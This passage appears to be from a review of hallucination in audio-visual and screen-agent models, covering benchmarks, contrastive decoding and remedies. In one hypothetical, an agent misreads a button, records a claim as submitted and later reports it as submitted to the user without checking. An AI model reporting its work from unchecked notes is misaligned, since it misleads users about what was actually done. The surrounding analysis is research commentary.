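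Pictures misled the models more than sounds did. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered "no" 34% of the time when the picture suggested an absent sound, and 82% of the time when the sound suggested an absent object. Given audio alone, it rejected only 14.5% of the absent sounds. These models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

Leng and colleagues attribute hallucinations to two causes, reliance on a single sense and false associations learned from training data. To test the first, they blurred the video with the hammer, and the model became less likely to report hammering. The demonstration is neat but uses only one clip for each kind of reliance. The evidence for the second cause is broader. Across 200 samples for each type of association, hallucinated answers tended to involve things that appear together more often in captions.

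A model given a video of a man in front of a boat described the man's voice and the splash of a jumping fish, though neither sound was in the recording. The example comes from *MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a January paper from KAIST, a South Korean university. The news site SecurityLab covered the research in August 2026 (Antipov, 2026, in *Нейросеть смотрит на лодку — и слышит плеск воды, которого нет*).

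Their method, modality-adaptive decoding, extends the contrastive decoding that researchers developed for images. It first asks the model whether the question requires audio, video or both, and turns the probabilities of those three words into weights. For the audio weight w, the basic calculation is

score = logit with the sound + 2.5 × w × (logit with the sound − logit with the sound degraded).

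Suppose a model is asked whether water is splashing. "Yes" has a logit of 2.0 with the real soundtrack and 1.9 with a degraded one, while "no" has logits of 1.5 and 0.9. If w is 0.8, "yes" scores 2.2 and "no" scores 2.7, so the model correctly answers "no". If w is only 0.1, "yes" still scores higher. The full method combines four comparisons of this kind, with sound and picture each intact or degraded, and needs four runs of the model for every token.

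On CMM, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 81.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and from 73.5% to 81.3% for VideoLLaMA2-AV. On AVHBench, the gains were 4.7 and 2.0 points, respectively. With all three weights equal, VideoLLaMA2-AV already reached 79.4% on CMM, so asking the model which modality it needs accounts for only about a quarter of its gain on that benchmark.

The dispute over contrastive decoding for images matters here too. Chung and colleagues turned off random sampling for every method, which removes one flaw in the earlier comparisons. But their main results give only accuracy, so we can't tell whether the method shifts answers towards "yes" or "no". Adding a constant to the "yes" score would be a useful control.

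### The right words from the wrong speaker

In a long recording, a model may hear a sentence correctly but attribute it to the wrong person. *OmniHalluc-L* (Zixuan Dong, Jiafu Tang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,800 pairs of claims about 638 videos that average 24 minutes. Both claims in a pair refer to real sounds and events in the video, but one connects them wrongly. The model sees one claim at a time and gets credit only if it accepts the true one and rejects the false one, so random guessing scores 25%.

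Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.5%, Qwen3-Omni 41.6% and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B 32.1%. Modality-adaptive decoding raised the scores of four open models by only 0.8 to 3.1 points, a smaller gain than on CMM's short clips. However, this test requires two right answers, so its scores are not directly comparable with those on CMM.

The researchers' own method shifts the soundtrack by 30 or 60 seconds, or swaps neighbouring segments, and records how the model's confidence changes. A small classifier trained on labelled videos then decides between "yes" and "no". The method raised Qwen3-Omni's score by 9.5 points, to 51.1%. But the same classifier reached 49.7% without the altered soundtracks, so most of the gain came from learning to interpret the model's ordinary confidence. This resembles adjusting the threshold for "yes" in the image experiments.

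### Seeing correctly and reasoning wrongly

An error about a video or a screen may begin in perception or in the reasoning that follows. Bowen Dong, Minheng Ni and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate reasoning errors with MIRAGE, a benchmark of 1,329 questions about still images, mostly in mathematics and science. They kept questions for which three open models described the image accurately but often reasoned wrongly.

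OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 49.7%. The researchers corrected the reasoning by hand for about a tenth of the questions that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B commonly missed, then asked the models to answer again. Accuracy rose from 12.1% to 68.5% for GPT-4o and from 10.4% to 72.4% for Qwen. Both models still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, which is more surprising than the improvement because corrected reasoning almost contains the answer.

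Increasing model size reduced spatial errors less than logical errors. Between the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, the share of responses with a logical error fell from 78.9% to 47.7%, and the share with a spatial error fell from 36.7% to 29.2%. The researchers describe the spatial result as no effective improvement, which understates a drop of a fifth. Some of the spatial errors may also be misperceptions, because the model under test could have misread an image that three other models described accurately.

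### When a misread button becomes a premise

A screen agent looks at a screenshot, clicks or types, and repeats this with the next screenshot. Suppose it is filing an insurance claim and misreads "Save draft" as "Submit". It clicks, notes that it has submitted the claim, and moves on to the next task. The button is no longer on the screen, but the note remains in the agent's input, and the agent treats it as fact in every later step. If the user asks whether the claim went through, the agent may answer from the note without checking.

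*HalluClear* (2026) sorts such failures into perception errors, such as seeing a button that isn't there or mistaking what a button does, and reasoning errors, such as ignoring an instruction. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) divides them by stage. An agent can plan badly, misread the screen, overlook a hidden operation, or choose the right button and click beside it. A memory that helps with one stage may not help with another. For example, a stored screenshot may show the agent what a finished form looks like, but it won't correct a click that misses the button.

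Small error rates add up over a long task. If errors were independent, an agent that reads each screen correctly 98% of the time would get through 30 screens without a misreading only 55% of the time. If it also noticed and repaired half of its mistakes at once, it would finish without an uncorrected misreading 74% of the time. Real errors are not independent, since an agent may misread a confusing icon every time it appears. Many misreadings are also harmless.

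Few studies measure how errors compound. The closest evidence is from HalluHard's text conversations, where some wrong references from a first answer reappeared in later ones. To measure compounding in agents, researchers could change one entry in an agent's notes from true to false and leave the screens unchanged. They could then count how many later actions depend on the false entry and how many steps pass before the agent notices it. The same experiment would work for robots, since a robot might wrongly record a cup as empty and then tip it over while putting it away.

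### Which remedies carry over

Retrieval carries over most clearly to video, because the missing evidence is often elsewhere in the recording. The system in *STRAND* processes four frames per second, which would catch the guard's half-second wave, and keeps a record of the objects' states. It then answers from 64 frames and the relevant entries in that record. With Gemini 3 Flash, it scored 76.8% on VideoHallucer, 9.3 points above GPT-5, but on the general test Video-MME it was 0.5 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gain therefore seems specific to questions that need such a record.

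The choice of frames matters more than their number. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, models that had rightly declined to answer usually gave the correct order once they received the two missing frames. Adding two frames from near the start and end instead barely changed accuracy for most models. The missing frames were hand-picked, whereas a real system would have to find the right moment itself. An agent that retrieves from memory also risks relying on a wrong record, like the note about the insurance claim.

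Calibration has had less testing beyond still images. The experiments with RLCR and VL-Calibration used text and still images, and the classifier for long videos was built to improve right-or-wrong decisions, not to produce accurate probabilities. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tests whether ten models abstain appropriately when video, sound and text disagree. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, receives a written description of the sound from another model. If that description is wrong, GPT-4o-mini's answer could be wrong even if it combines the evidence properly. A calibrated agent would also need a probability for each action, since misreading a "Delete" button does more harm than misreading a menu.

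Changing the training data is the most widely tested remedy on video. Huang and colleagues list 22 remedies and conclude that those requiring training offer substantial gains, up to 36.5%, and the others more limited ones. Their table only weakly supports this. The two largest gains in accuracy, 36.5% and 33.8%, are for the early models Video-LLaVA and Video-LLaMA. The other gains in accuracy range from 2.0% to 9.2% with training and from 1.6% to 9.1% without it. These figures come from different models and tests, so they can't establish which approach is better.

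Several training methods for video adapt the counterfactual pairs used for images. One keeps the objects in a description the same and changes the action, so the model has to attend to the motion. Another uses preference pairs that move objects or events to the wrong part of the video, and it reduced errors by 27.7% on a measure of mixed-up scenes. The sets of frames from Feng and colleagues suggest another kind of training example. The recording and question stay the same, but the right answer changes from an order of events to "unclear" when the decisive frames are missing. Muting or replacing the soundtrack would create similar examples for questions about sound.
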